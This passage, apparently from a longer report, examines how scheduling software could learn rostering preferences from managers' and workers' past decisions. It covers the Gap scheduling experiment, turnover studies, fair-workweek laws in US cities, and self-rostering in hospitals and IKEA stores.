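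The 7% rise in sales and the first report's 5% rise in productivity can't be combined. Productivity is sales divided by hours, so together they would imply that hours rose by about 2%, but the journal article found that labour fell. The article's own figures are consistent, since a 3.3% rise in sales and a 1.8% fall in labour give a rise in productivity of about 5% (1.033 / 0.982 ≈ 1.05).

The journal article's 3.3% is therefore the figure to use for the average effect on sales. The first report's estimate of $2.9 million in extra revenue needs the same caution. It is an average gain of $4,363 a week multiplied by 19 stores and 35 weeks. The only direct expense counted against it is about $31,200 for the extra staff, and the time managers spent introducing the changes is left out.

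### What the package can and cannot prove

The stores adopted several changes at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The extra staff make the results hardest to interpret, because a store with more people at busy times may sell more even if schedules stay erratic. Total labour fell, so Gap's higher sales didn't simply come from more hours, but adding staff where they had been missing may explain some of the gain.

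Lu, Du and Peng (2022), in *The Impact of Schedule Consistency on Shift Worker Productivity*, measured how many items per second 126 cashiers at a local grocer scanned across 1.2 million shopping baskets. Working at consistent times of day raised speed by an average of 0.95%, and working on consistent days of the week raised it by 1.63%. For new cashiers, the gains were 3.39% and 7.93%. The researchers allowed for differences between cashiers, stores and times of day, but they did not assign the schedules at random.

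Managers often give the steadiest schedules to experienced workers as a reward, which is the reverse of what these results suggest. This seems to have happened at Gap, where the variation in weekly hours, relative to each person's average, fell by 4% for workers with average tenure and by 6% for those who had been there about four years. Software that copied this habit would give consistent shifts to the people whose speed depends on them least. The habit may still help with retention, because preliminary results suggested that fewer of Gap's experienced workers quit. A company that wants new cashiers to work faster and experienced ones to stay has to decide how much each goal matters, and past schedules record only the compromise its managers reached.

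The experiment does show that the customary schedules in these stores were not the best available, even for the company. Software trained on the comparison stores would have learned to reproduce those less productive schedules.

A study of 41 stores by Mani, Kesavan and Swaminathan suggests that Gap was not unusual. According to *the retail scheduling paradox*, a blog post by the supplier Quinyx, every store in the study had too few staff during its busiest three hours of the day and more than its customer numbers justified at other times.

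One solution would be to copy only the best managers. *Managers and Productivity in Retail* (Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson, 2023) found that managers explain a large share of the differences in productivity between stores. But the data available to the researchers generally did little to explain which managers were good, so a company would have to choose which managers to copy by their results. A manager may also have achieved high sales per hour at the workers' expense.

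### Learning from who quits

Software could instead learn from what happened after each schedule. If the people who worked clopenings soon quit, the software would give clopenings a higher penalty, however often a manager had assigned them.

Gallino and Apaolaza (2026), in *The Solution to Service-Worker Churn*, looked for such patterns in 280 million shifts worked by 1.3 million people at 20 US retail chains. On average, the chains kept only 52% of their frontline workers for a year. The researchers calculated 166 variables from the scheduling records and grouped them into five dimensions:

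- **Consistency:** whether people worked similar days, times and hours from week to week.
- **Predictability:** how much notice they received.
- **Control:** how often managers approved their requests for time off or changed availability.
- **Fatigue:** short rests, clopenings and long runs of working days.
- **Fairness:** whether people got less notice, worse shifts or fewer approvals than colleagues in the same store.

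The control measure counts only requests that reached the system, so it leaves out workers who are afraid to ask. The fairness measure compares colleagues with each other, so a store that treats everyone equally badly scores as fair.

To find the variables that best predicted who would leave, Gallino and Apaolaza used LASSO regression. In its basic form, this method chooses a coefficient *β*ⱼ for each variable *j* by minimizing

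Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)² + λ · Σⱼ |*β*ⱼ|

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 if worker *i* left and 0 if they stayed, and *ŷ*ᵢ is the model's prediction from the scheduling variables. The second term penalizes every nonzero coefficient, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A variable that improves the predictions too little to offset the penalty gets a coefficient of exactly zero and drops out of the model.

Gallino and Apaolaza ran the analysis separately for each company, state and group of workers. The strongest predictors differed:

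| Workers or stores | Strongest scheduling predictors of quitting |
|---|---|
| Part-time and newer workers | Short rests, long runs of working days, unstable starting times |
| Full-time and longer-serving workers | Unfairness and inconsistency |
| Busy grocery and convenience stores | Fatigue and lack of rest |
| Fashion and cosmetics stores | Unfairness and inconsistency |
| Midwest and South | Irregular working days |
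| Coastal states | Unfairness |

At two of the 20 chains, scheduling had almost no effect on turnover. A single set of weights learned from all the chains would therefore fit many stores badly. The same problem would arise within a store if new and long-serving workers left for different reasons.

The analysis that Gallino and Apaolaza compare to a "truth detector" identifies predictors of quitting, which may not be its causes. Retailers that gave two to three weeks' notice lost about 5% of their staff each month, while those that gave less than a week lost 7% to 8%. At those rates, the first group would keep about 54% of its original staff after a year and the second about 39%. But retailers that plan further ahead may also pay better or have calmer managers. One chain with 12 days' notice lost less than 4% of its staff a month, while another with similar notice lost staff at nearly twice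 that rate.

The records may also show bad schedules before a resignation that the schedules didn't cause. A worker who has already decided to leave may ask for more days off to attend interviews, or a manager who expects somebody to leave may give them fewer good shifts.

LASSO may keep one variable and drop another when the two nearly always occur together, as clopenings and short rests do. A company that took the result literally might ban clopenings but still allow equally short rests between other shifts.

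Gallino and Apaolaza recommend trying changes in a few stores before extending them. If a company picks stores at random and gives their workers longer rests, differences in pay or management should even out between these stores and the rest, provided there are enough stores, and so be less likely to distort the comparison. The company can also test schedules that no manager has used, which it can't evaluate from past records.

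A good test can miss a benefit if it measures the wrong outcome. The Gap package increased sales and gave workers more say over their days, but it did not reduce overall turnover during the experiment. If scheduling software had been set to evaluate schedules only by turnover, its results would have given no reason to adopt the package.

The most serious objection is that people can only quit if they can afford to. Gallino and Apaolaza cite estimates that replacing a frontline worker costs between 50% and 200% of annual wages. Ana earns about $19,500 a year for 25 hours a week at $15 an hour, so replacing her would cost the shop at least roughly $10,000. Suppose Ben earns the same but could easily find another job, and refusing him a Saturday off raises the chance that he quits by one percentage point. Refusing him would then cost the shop about $100 on average. Ana lives near her father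 and knows of no other job within reach, so refusing her raises the chance that she quits by only a tenth of a point, which costs the shop about $10 on average.

If cover costs $75, software that minimizes the cost of turnover will grant Ben's request and refuse Ana's, even if Ben barely minds working and Ana values the day off at $150. Among workers with few other job options, low turnover can mean either that the schedules are good or that people are putting up with bad ones.

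Gallino and Apaolaza found that fatigue had a stronger effect on turnover in lower-income areas, while workers in higher-income areas responded more to fairness and predictability. Workers in lower-income areas may care less about fairness, or they may care just as much but leave only when they are too exhausted to continue. A company that accepted the first explanation would offer fair schedules only at stores in higher-income areas.

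Turnover data could still help correct a manager's underestimate of what refusing time off costs the shop. If the manager would pay only $60 to give Ben the day off, but a careful test puts the shop's expected loss from refusing at $100, using the higher figure is better for both Ben and the company. Data on lateness, absences and sales could also add to that estimate, but it would include Ana's loss only where that loss also costs the shop money.

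## What fair-workweek laws require and what they leave open

If a shop cancels Ana's shift the night before, it avoids paying her wages, but she may still have to pay the neighbour who agreed to sit with her father. A fair-workweek law makes the shop bear part of that loss. San Francisco introduced the first one in 2015. Schneider and Harknett (2026), in *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?*, count nine cities and one state, Oregon, with such laws. Most of the laws cover retail and food service, usually only at larger employers, but Chicago's also covers health care, warehouses and factories.

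### Common rules and local differences

Most of the laws have these provisions:

- Employers must publish the schedule 14 days ahead.
- If they change it later, they owe the worker predictability pay.
- Workers may refuse a clopening, and earn extra if they accept one.
- Employers must offer new hours to current staff before hiring anyone else.

Workers can usually also refuse hours that a manager adds after publishing the schedule, and many employers must give new hires a written estimate of their hours.

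The details vary by city and industry. A clopening means less than nine hours' rest in Philadelphia and less than 11 in New York City's fast-food restaurants. Employers must pay an extra $40 for one in Philadelphia, $100 in New York, and time and a half for the second shift in Los Angeles. San Francisco has no clopening rule. New York's shops only have to give 72 hours' notice of schedules.

New York's rules for fast food go furthest. Since 2021, employers there have had to give each worker a regular schedule and keep each new roster consistent with it. They also can't cut anyone's hours by more than 15% unless the worker consents or there is a genuine economic reason. Without one of these exceptions, somebody with 20 regular hours a week can't be cut below 17.

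Los Angeles may soon extend its law, which covers retailers with at least 300 employees worldwide. In August 2026 a committee of the Los Angeles City Council (2026) proposed adding fast-food chains with 60 or more establishments nationally. The full council adopted an amended version of the committee's report 10 to 2 on September 8, according to CityHallPass' *LA City Council Economic Development and Jobs Committee agenda, Dec 4, 2026* (2026). The city attorney's draft ordinance was on the committee's agenda for December 4, so the extension was not yet law at the start of December.

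### Rules, prices and consent

Whoever sets up a rostering system has to decide how to represent each provision. Kwon and Raman set out the terms of the Los Angeles law in the appendix to *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules*. Together with New York's rules, they show three forms a provision can take:

| What the employer wants to do | Where | Form in the software |
|---|---|---|
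| Publish less than 14 days ahead | Los Angeles shops | Hard constraint |
| Cut a shift within 72 hours | New York shops | Hard constraint |
| Cut a shift after publication | Los Angeles shops | Price: half pay for the lost hours |
| Move a shift after publication | Los Angeles shops | Price: one hour's pay |
| Assign a clopening with under ten hours' rest | Los Angeles shops | Hard constraint unless the worker consents in writing, then a price |
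| Cut regular hours by more than 15% | New York fast food | Hard constraint unless the worker consents or there is an economic reason |

A New York shop can't lawfully cut a shift the day before, even if it expects few customers, but a Los Angeles shop can if it compensates the worker. A chain whose rostering system used the same objective in both cities would either break the law in New York or rule out cuts that are legal in Los Angeles.

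The regular-schedule rule also makes each roster depend on earlier ones. Most rostering software can plan each week independently, but in a New York restaurant it needs every worker's regular schedule as an input.

The duty to offer hours to current staff applies to hiring, which happens outside the roster. A Los Angeles shop must post the available work for at least 72 hours before it hires someone new. If the software only assigns existing staff, any breach of this rule would come from the person who hires a new part-timer.

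### The price of cutting a shift

Suppose Ana's shop is in Los Angeles and pays her $20 an hour. A week before a four-hour shift, the forecast falls and the software considers cutting it. That would save $80 in wages and cost $40 in predictability pay. If *V* is what her work would be worth to the shop, *w* her hourly wage, *h* the length of the shift and *c* the predictability pay, software that minimizes the shop's costs will cut the shift whenever

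*V* < *w* · *h* − *c*

Here the right-hand side is $80 − $40 = $40, compared with $80 without the law. The law therefore saves Ana's shift if her work is worth between $40 and $80, but the shop still cuts it if the work is worth less than $40. If she has already paid the neighbour $50, the $40 she gets for a cut shift leaves her $10 out of pocket on a day when she expected to come out $30 ahead.

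A fixed premium for cutting a shift protects short shifts best, whereas a premium of half the lost pay protects long and short shifts in proportion. New York's fast-food premium for a cancelled or reduced shift is a fixed amount between $20 and $75. At $75, cancelling a four-hour shift at $20 an hour would save the employer only $5, and cancelling a three-hour shift would cost $15 more than it saved in wages.

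Software can also find gaps that a busy manager would overlook. In Los Angeles, an employer owes half pay only when it cuts a shift by at least 15 minutes. Sending 100 people home 14 minutes early would save about $467 in wages at Ana's rate, with no predictability pay owed. A program that minimizes cost to the minute will find this saving even if nobody intends it, unless its objective also penalizes small cuts.

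The premiums affect the published roster too. Suppose the shop doesn't know two weeks ahead whether it will need Ana on a Saturday. If it publishes a four-hour shift and then cuts it, it owes her $40. If it leaves the shift out and later asks her to come in, it owes her one extra hour's pay, or $20. With a 60% chance of needing her, publishing the shift costs an average of $16 in premiums (40% of $40), and leaving it out costs $12 (60% of $20). Software that minimizes premiums would publish the shift only if the chance were above two-thirds. Ana would get fewer guaranteed hours and more late requests, all within the law. (She could refuse the request, so a careful shop would also count the risk of having nobody.)

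### What a recorded "yes" means

Los Angeles requires no predictability pay when an employee initiates a schedule change or volunteers to cover for an absent colleague. If the shop can record the extra shift as Ana's idea, adding it late costs nothing extra, so the cheapest policy is to leave out every shift the shop isn't sure it will need. Kwon and Raman point out that employers have a strong incentive to present changes as voluntary.

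Other cities treat consent differently. Chicago employers don't owe the extra pay if they and the worker agree in writing to a change that doesn't reduce hours. New York's fast-food employers must pay extra for added or changed hours even if the worker wants them, so they have no reason to relabel a manager's request as the worker's.

For *How are Municipal-Level Fair Workweek Laws Playing Out on the Ground?*, Lambert, Henly and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,781 retail and food-service workers in and around Chicago, Seattle and New York. Among workers in covered jobs whose manager had added or moved hours, 64% said the manager had asked for their agreement, but only 47% said someone had documented it before the change. This means that many agreements go unrecorded.

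Of the covered workers who had turned down a request in the previous three months, 85% reported at least one bad consequence, compared with 76% in nearby areas without a law. Over a third got fewer or worse hours in the following weeks. Most workers also thought that agreeing to changes would help them get the shifts they wanted. Ana's signature on a consent form may therefore mean that she wanted the shift, needed the money or was afraid to say no. A refusal is clearer evidence of her preference, because she had a reason not to refuse.

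Software that copied the habit of giving fewer hours to people who refuse late shifts would also carry a legal risk. In Los Angeles, an employer that takes adverse action against a worker within 90 days of the worker using a right under the law must rebut a presumption of retaliation. The software could trigger that presumption without any manager deciding to punish anyone.

### Rosters made at other prices

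A shop that starts using a learned objective after a law takes effect will probably have years of rosters from before it. Back then, cutting Ana's four-hour shift cost the shop nothing, so a manager who cared only about cost would have cut it whenever her work was worth less than $80. Suppose software copies this habit when her work is worth $60. Keeping the shift would cost the shop a net $20, but cutting it now costs $40, so the copied decision is worse for both Ana and the shop.

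Inverse optimization can handle the change better than direct prediction because it separates prices from the manager's weights. An analyst can infer from old decisions how much the manager would pay to avoid disrupting Ana's week, then add predictability pay as a new cost. This assumes that the law hasn't changed how managers think about late cuts, but some may have become more careful, and others may feel that $40 makes up for a late cut.

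Rosters from after the law cause the opposite error if the analyst forgets the premium. Suppose the manager keeps a shift when the work is worth only $50:

| | Net cost of keeping the shift | Cost of cutting it | Apparent reason for keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium included | $30 | $40 | Keeping it was cheaper |
| Premium left out | $30 | $0 | Sparing Ana was worth at least $30 to the manager |

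The second line includes a concern for Ana that the manager's decision doesn't show. If the company then adds the $40 premium to an objective that already contains the $30 weight, it counts the effect of the law twice. The software will keep shifts whose work is worth as little as $10. Ana benefits from this mistake only until somebody notices the wage bill and removes the weight.

The notice rule also limits the information available when a roster is published. Before the law, a manager could wait for Thursday's weather forecast to decide on Saturday's staff. Under a 14-day rule, the software has to publish the roster before that forecast exists, so a past roster that includes the manager's late changes is a poor example to copy. It is more useful to learn from the roster as first published and to store each later change separately, with its date, its cost and who asked for it.

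### Rosters that broke the law

Some past rosters show decisions that the employer had no right to make. In December 2025, New York City announced a $38.9 million settlement with Starbucks, the largest worker-protection settlement in the city's history. *Mayor Adams, DCWP Announce $38 Million Settlement With Starbucks* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2025) reports that investigators found more than 500,000 violations of the fair-workweek law at over 300 locations since 2021. Most Starbucks employees in the city never received regular schedules. The company routinely cut employees' hours by more than 15% and kept hiring while it denied current staff extra shifts.

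Starbucks agreed to pay more than $35.5 million to over 15,000 workers, plus $3.4 million in penalties and costs. Most hourly employees get $50 for each week they worked between July 2021 and July 2024. The company's *Navigating NYC's Fair Workweek Law* calls the city's laws complex and says the payments are "about compliance, not unpaid wages". It also mentions upgrades to the company's scheduling tools, including one for automated regular scheduling.

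Software trained on such rosters can still allow unlawful cuts after the missing rules are added as hard constraints. Suppose a worker had 20 regular hours a week, and the manager unlawfully cut this to 14 for the last six weeks of a 12-week period. Nobody recorded a regular schedule, so the software estimates one from the 12-week average, which is 17 hours. It then applies the 15% limit to that estimate and allows a cut to about 14.5 hours. Applied to the actual 20 hours, the limit would have been 17, so most of the unlawful cut remains.

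Violations can also distort the weights. The Belgian method of counting broken rules would treat each unlawful clopening as evidence that the employer cares little about rest. Even if that is true, it doesn't justify giving rest a low weight. A hard constraint would stop the software from assigning clopenings without consent, but the low weight would still make the software more likely to ask for consent.

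Fines are a poor substitute for a hard constraint. The Starbucks settlement covered more than 500,000 violations and comes to less than $78 for each, which is below the $100 premium for one lawful clopening. That average mixes serious violations with minor ones, and a settlement is usually lower than what a city could have claimed. In a petition against Starbucks, DCWP, the city's worker-protection department, lists $300 for each failure to pay the premium for a cancelled shift, plus a civil penalty of $500 for a first violation. Even with these larger penalties, software that treated the expected fine as just another cost would break the law whenever the fine or the chance of detection was low enough.

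A roster alone often doesn't show whether it was lawful, which makes unlawful rosters hard to remove. Two closely spaced shifts look the same whether the worker signed a consent form and received the premium or had no choice. Kwon and Raman had detailed shift records from seven retail chains but could not tell whether anybody had received predictability pay. To identify unlawful rosters, a company has to match its rosters with payroll and consent records.

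The Los Angeles law makes this easier. For three years, employers must keep their schedules, offers of extra hours and the replies, and workers' consent to clopenings. They must also keep all correspondence about schedule changes, including requests, approvals and denials. Ana's shop lost these records by using a desk diary and overwriting its roster, though they still wouldn't include the Saturdays she never asked for.

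### What has changed for workers

Kwon and Raman's Los Angeles study covers seven chains, with 175 stores in the city and about 21,000 in all. It compares how schedules changed for workers in Los Angeles and for workers elsewhere. The law added an average of 1.31 days' notice per shift, and the share of shifts with less than 14 days' notice fell from 49.9% to 34.8%. Starting times and weekly hours became no more consistent, which is unsurprising because the law requires notice but doesn't require schedules to be similar from week to week.

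All seven chains used the same commercial AI scheduling tool. It didn't learn from managers' overrides, and none of the chains altered it because of the law. It already produced drafts three to four weeks ahead, and the researchers measured notice from the last change to each shift. So the improvement must have come from managers finishing their changes earlier or making fewer late ones. If the tool had imitated their old edits, it might have made this harder.

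About a third of shifts still had short notice. These late changes may have been exempt from the law, compensated with extra pay, or unlawful. Part-time workers gained less than full-time workers, either because stores use part-timers to cover unexpected demand or because part-timers can't afford to refuse a late shift. The city's minimum wage also rose three months after the law took effect, but an increase the year before had not changed how much notice workers got.

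A larger survey covering several laws found a clear increase in notice. *Fair Workweek Laws in the U.S.* (Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez, 2026) used answers from 87,123 workers at large service-sector firms to compare changes in Seattle, Oregon, New York, Philadelphia and Chicago with changes in the same industries in places without a law. The share of workers with at least two weeks' notice rose by 13 percentage points, or about 29%, according to the trade publication HR Dive. These figures imply a rise from roughly 45% to 58%. The share who had worked a clopening in the past month fell by 8 points, and the share whose shift times had changed fell by 7. Cancelled shifts and on-call work showed no significant change. Workers reported only whether each problem had occurred in the past month, so a fall from five late changes to one would not appear in the results.

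Effects differed between places, which Schneider and colleagues take as a sign that local enforcement matters. The survey by Lambert and colleagues shows how uneven compliance is. These are the shares of workers in each situation who reported what the law requires:

| Requirement | Covered jobs | Similar jobs nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the length set by the local law | 54.2% | 42.0% |
| Extra pay for closely spaced shifts | 63.1% | 50.2% |
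| Extra pay for added or moved hours | 60.0% | 37.8% |
| Part pay for a cancelled regular shift | 71.9% | 69.9% |
| Part pay when a manager sends them home early | 32.2% | 31.0% |

Most of the difference in notice came from Seattle, where 57% of covered workers got two weeks' notice, compared with 32% in Chicago and 31% in New York's fast-food restaurants. The researchers had no data from before the laws, so some of these differences may predate them.

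The last line matters most for the shift-cutting example. If shops in Los Angeles paid for only 32% of late cuts, cutting Ana's four-hour shift would cost an average of about $13 instead of $40. A manager who counted only money would then cut the shift if its work was worth less than about $67. In the three cities Lambert and colleagues studied, workers not covered by such a law received this pay almost as often, so the laws seem to have added very little to the average cost of a late cut. A rostering system that always counted the full premium would treat workers better than many managers do now.

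### Employers' objections

Employers have argued for years that these laws would lower wages, reduce benefits or change hiring, according to Maurer's *Study Finds Fair Workweek Laws Improve Schedule Predictability* (2026). When Colorado considered a fair-workweek law, the state's restaurant association said that 92% of restaurants would probably cut employees' hours and 95% would probably stop hiring people who need flexible schedules, such as students and single parents. Restaurant owners and business groups opposing the Los Angeles extension say it would raise food costs and threaten local restaurants, according to KFI AM 640's *Fast Food Employees Call on LA Council to Support Fair Work Ordinance* (2025).

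Most of the evidence so far is against the fear that fair-workweek laws reduce hours, though the fear is reasonable, since the two-thirds calculation above shows why a cost-minimizing shop might publish fewer of them. Kwon and Raman found no evidence that Los Angeles stores reduced hours or hiring, or used more part-timers. Schneider and colleagues found no significant change in usual weekly hours, wages or benefits. An earlier version of Kwon and Raman's research found 12% less hiring in Philadelphia, but that could also result from employers offering hours to current staff first, as the law intends.

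Yelowitz (2022) used US government survey data and reached a different conclusion. In the four places studied, the laws were associated with a rise of 9 percentage points in part-time work, mostly among people who wanted full-time jobs. Schneider and Harknett, whose review includes several of their own studies, note that Yelowitz had to assume people work in the city where they live. That assumption could put many workers in the wrong group, especially around large cities, but it doesn't show the finding is false.

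Less is known about how these laws affect flexibility. The Los Angeles Chamber of Commerce said predictive scheduling threatened flexibility for both employees and employers, and a retail coordinator in the city expected absences to cause "even more of a scramble". The law does allow some flexibility, because the shop owes nothing when employees ask for changes or volunteers cover for absent colleagues. But managers may become less willing to grant informal favours that they now have to document. Kwon and Raman could not measure how much flexibility workers lost, or how the law affected sales and profits. Steadier schedules raised sales in the Gap experiment, but it tested a package of measures that most of these laws don't require.

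In Emeryville, California, a survey of working parents found that the city's fair-workweek law led to fewer but longer working days, with no significant change in total hours. That change might suit a parent who pays for childcare by the day but not one who has to collect a child at 3 p.m.

Gruber (2026) compared Oregon's retail and food sectors with other industries in the state and with other states, before and after Oregon's law, and found no overall effect on total employment or hours. In some of the models, however, men's employment, hours and earnings rose slightly while women's fell, especially among new hires. Suggested reasons include managers expecting men to be easier to schedule under the new rules, and men being more willing to accept late changes that broke those rules. The data includes some workers the law doesn't cover, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But if managers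 did respond in this way, software trained only on rosters from after the law would learn to give men more of the hours.

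## Learning from workers' requests, swaps and self-rostering

Ana's manager made decisions as if her Saturday off were worth about $75, although it was worth $150 to her. Her own decisions may give a better estimate. Workers ask for days off, fill in availability forms and trade shifts with colleagues, and in some hospitals they draft their own rosters. Software can treat each of these choices as a demonstration from which to infer the worker's priorities instead of the manager's.

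### What the worker chooses between

To interpret a choice, an analyst has to know what else the worker could have chosen. The alternatives depend on the kind of record:

| Record | Worker chooses between | What it reveals | What it hides | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a day off | Asking and not asking | The day matters enough to ask | How much it matters, and wishes left unspoken for fear of losing hours | Ask for three Saturdays to get one |
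| Declared availability | Offering and withholding hours | Times the worker says are impossible | Which of the offered hours they would like | Withhold hours that are merely unpleasant |
| Swap | Their own shift and a colleague's | Which of the two they would rather work | Favours, and trades nobody offered | Claim popular shifts in order to trade them |
| Bid or pick | The shifts still open at their turn | The best of what was left | What they would have picked first | Bid high only where others compete |
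| Self-rostering | Whole rosters that meet the ward's rules | Which combinations of shifts suit them | Wishes the rules already excluded | Enter early and leave the gaps to others |

The rules for changing a worker's record of available hours can bias it. In *IKEA Self-Scheduling Intervention*, Schneider and Harknett (2024) describe software features that IKEA introduced in five US stores between late 2022 and September 2023. When employees offered more hours, the system approved the change automatically, but a manager had to approve any reduction. If Ana worked there and offered her Sunday mornings during one expensive month, they would stay on her record until a manager agreed to remove them.

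Limits on requests can make them more informative. *Managing Sustainable Working Hours within Participatory Working Time Scheduling* (Epstein, Arakelian and colleagues, 2023) reports that nurses in some Swedish hospital wards may veto shifts, with allowances ranging from one veto a week to three in ten weeks. A nurse who dreads five shifts but has three vetoes must decide which three are worst. But she won't use a veto on a shift she expects to avoid anyway, so the shifts she doesn't veto aren't necessarily ones she would accept. Bidding with a fixed number of points has the same weakness. If Ben badly wants Tuesday off but expects no competition for it, he will bid almost nothing.

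### From swaps to estimated preferences

A swap gives a direct comparison. If Ben gives up a Saturday shift for a Tuesday shift of the same length and pay, he preferred the Tuesday that week. A simple choice model turns many such comparisons into numbers by assuming that people usually, but not always, take the shift they value more:

P(*B* over *A*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*u*_B − *u*_A)))

Here *u*_A and *u*_B are the values of the two shifts to the worker. If they are equal, the worker takes *B* half the time. This is the formula used earlier for an erratic manager, with the worker as the decision maker. It can also be used to infer the difference in value from the worker's choices, since that difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of acceptances to refusals.

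Suppose colleagues offered Ben 60 swaps over two years:

| Ben's shift | Shift offered | Ben's answers | Difference in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday opening | Weekday opening | 16 yes, 4 no | ln(16/4) = 1.39 |
| Weekday closing | Weekday opening | 12 yes, 8 no | ln(12/8) = 0.41 |
| Weekday closing with $10 extra pay | Weekday opening | 10 yes, 10 no | ln(10/10) = 0 |

Working on a Saturday therefore lowers the value of a shift by 1.39, and closing lowers it by 0.41. The third line shows that $10 makes up for closing, so each dollar is worth about 0.041 and Ben would need about $34 to make up for a Saturday. The model can also predict his answer to an offer he never had. Swapping a Saturday opening for a weekday closing would raise the value of his shift by 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98, so he should accept about 73% of the time. With messier data, an analyst would fit all the values at once by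 choosing those that make the recorded answers most probable.

These estimates are rough. With only 20 answers in the first line, the 95% confidence interval for the Saturday figure runs from about 0.3 to 2.5. Few workers receive that many offers, so an analyst would probably have to combine several people's answers and assume they feel similarly about Saturdays.

The system needs data on refused swaps as well as accepted ones. If the shop kept only completed swaps, the first line would show 16 yes and 0 no, and the best-fitting value would be infinite. IKEA's new features send a proposed swap to the colleague, who accepts or rejects it, so a system of this kind can record both answers.

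Even a complete log of swaps doesn't show why a worker agreed to one. Ben may take Ana's Saturday shift because her father is ill, and the model would wrongly infer that he likes working Saturdays. People with few friends at work may receive fewer swap offers, which leaves less data about them.

Leaving out pay can cause a more serious error. Suppose Carla, a nurse, can choose between day and night shifts, and nights pay $40 more. She takes the night 15 times out of 20. A model that leaves out pay values nights at ln(15/5) = 1.10 above days, which implies that she prefers them. If a dollar matters as much to her as to Ben, the premium is worth 40 × 0.041 = 1.64. The night itself is then worth 1.10 − 1.64 = −0.54 relative to the day, so she would need about $13 extra to find the two shifts equally attractive. Without the premium, she would choose nights only about 37% of the time.

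If the hospital's software inferred that Carla likes nights, it might keep assigning them to her after the hospital had cut the night premium. Including pay in the estimate of her preferences prevents that mistake, but the estimate still depends on her finances. If her rent falls, she may no longer be willing to work nights for an extra $40.

### Self-rostering in hospitals

Self-rostering produces more data than occasional swaps because everybody proposes a whole roster. Epstein and colleagues interviewed 11 managers and nine staffing assistants in four Swedish regions about self-rostering. The steps resemble the three rounds at the Dutch hospital that supplied ORTEC's data. Nurses' first proposals cover five to 12 weeks and must include a minimum number of evenings, weekends or nights. Filling the gaps then takes one to three weeks. *Automating the self-scheduling process of nurses in Swedish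 healthcare* (Rönnberg and Larsson, 2010) reports a pilot study of software for this work that used integer linear programming, a standard method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no assignments.

Rules constrain even workers' first proposals. A nurse who must include four evenings will enter the four she minds least, and a program that ignored this requirement would wrongly infer that she wants to work four evenings.

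The Danish PRIO project tested whether self-rostering is good for workers. It compared 14 workplaces that introduced it with 14 that did not, and surveyed 840 employees at the start and again a year later. *Implementation of self-rostering (the PRIO-project)* (2012) covers working hours and health, while Albertsen, Garde and colleagues (2014), in *Work-life balance among shift workers*, cover family life. The workplaces used three versions:

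| Version | What staff could choose | Employer's aim | Results after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Starting time and length of shifts, in 15-minute steps | Satisfaction and well-being | Less need for recovery; no significant change in family life |
| B | Predefined shifts | Satisfaction and well-being | Less need for recovery, less distress, better sleep, fewer conflicts between work and family |
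| C | Predefined shifts | Efficient use of staff | No effect on health; more conflicts between work and family, less time with children |

Staff in groups B and C both chose from predefined shifts, yet family life improved in one group and got worse in the other. Albertsen and colleagues also interviewed about 25 employees and 15 managers, and concluded that the employer's aim was crucial. The study was not randomized, and the workplaces were already planning to introduce self-rostering, so other differences between them may have contributed. Even so, a hospital can't assume that a roster serves its nurses well just because they entered the shifts themselves.

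In version A, the odds of working unusually short shifts rose almost fivefold, as did the odds of working unusually long ones. (If 10% of staff had worked long shifts before, about 35% would afterwards.) The study found no harm to health overall, and most recommendations for acceptable shift work still held. Even so, a nurse may choose long shifts to get more days off and end up too tired to work safely, so a rostering system that learns from such choices still needs hard constraints on rest.

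The health benefits did not depend on how much people's hours had changed. One explanation is that having a say in their hours helped people more than the hours themselves. If so, a hospital that learned its nurses' preferences and then stopped asking them could give them the hours they would have chosen and still lose much of the benefit.

Toronto's municipal care homes kept asking part-time nurses which shifts they preferred, and their software builds rosters from the answers. Most nurses got the shifts they preferred most, according to *Optimization Helps Scheduling Nursing Staff at the Long-Term Care Homes* (2021). Making a roster used to take up to tens of hours over two weeks, but the software usually takes 15 minutes. The researchers expected fewer absences but could not test this because the city didn't collect absence data systematically.

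Self-rostering can also favour whoever enters their wishes first. Suppose a ward uses a whiteboard, and Carla is working nights when it goes up. By the time she reaches it, only Friday evenings are left. Software that learned from the board would infer that she likes Friday evenings, and might give them to her next time even if she could choose first. The ward can avoid this by having everybody submit their wishes before seeing anyone else's. Staff also need paid time to enter their wishes. Some of the people Epstein and colleagues interviewed thought lack of time was one reason some employees did not engage with the process.

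### Requests and swaps in shops

Before the new features, IKEA employees had predictable rosters but little control over them. Schneider and Harknett analysed survey answers from 612 hourly workers at 15 US stores. Nearly 90% got at least two weeks' notice, but only 15% had even some control over when their shifts started and ended, and 31% said they could easily swap shifts. A swap required a paper form signed by both workers and both their managers. Because this paperwork discouraged swaps, their small number was not a sign that workers were satisfied with their rosters.

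The new features let employees swap shifts without a manager's signature. Employees could also ask for unfilled shifts or for a colleague to cover one of theirs, subject to a manager's approval. During the trial, they could use the features only on a computer, because the phone version would have shown them to the comparison stores too. The data would therefore include fewer swaps by an employee who had only a phone, however much they disliked their shifts.

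Five stores tried the features and ten were the comparison group. The researchers and IKEA chose the stores together, and two of the original trial stores moved to the comparison group after managers objected and technical problems arose. The trial stores were therefore ones where managers were relatively willing to give up some control. Harknett, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report the trial's effects in a follow-up.

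Managers' habits also affect how many requests workers make. Among the 20 US retail chains that Gallino and Apaolaza studied, the share of schedule-change requests that managers approved ranged from less than half to nearly all, so the number of requests can't be compared directly between chains with such different rates. Chains that approved most requests and also gave ample notice had almost half the turnover of less flexible ones, though the chain with the lowest turnover approved only two-thirds. *Employee time-off request management in retail stores*, a 2026 working paper by Kwon, examines how shops handle time off.

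### Different choices under the same rules

Workers' choices also depend on their lives outside work. In *Why Do Women Earn Less Than Men?*, Bolotnyy and Emanuel (2021) studied 3,011 full-time bus and train operators at the MBTA, Boston's public transport authority, from 2011 to 2017. Every three months, operators picked their routes, days and hours in order of seniority. Supervisors had to offer overtime in the same order, so men and women with equal seniority had the same options. Women still earned 89 cents for every dollar men earned, because they worked less overtime and took more unpaid leave.

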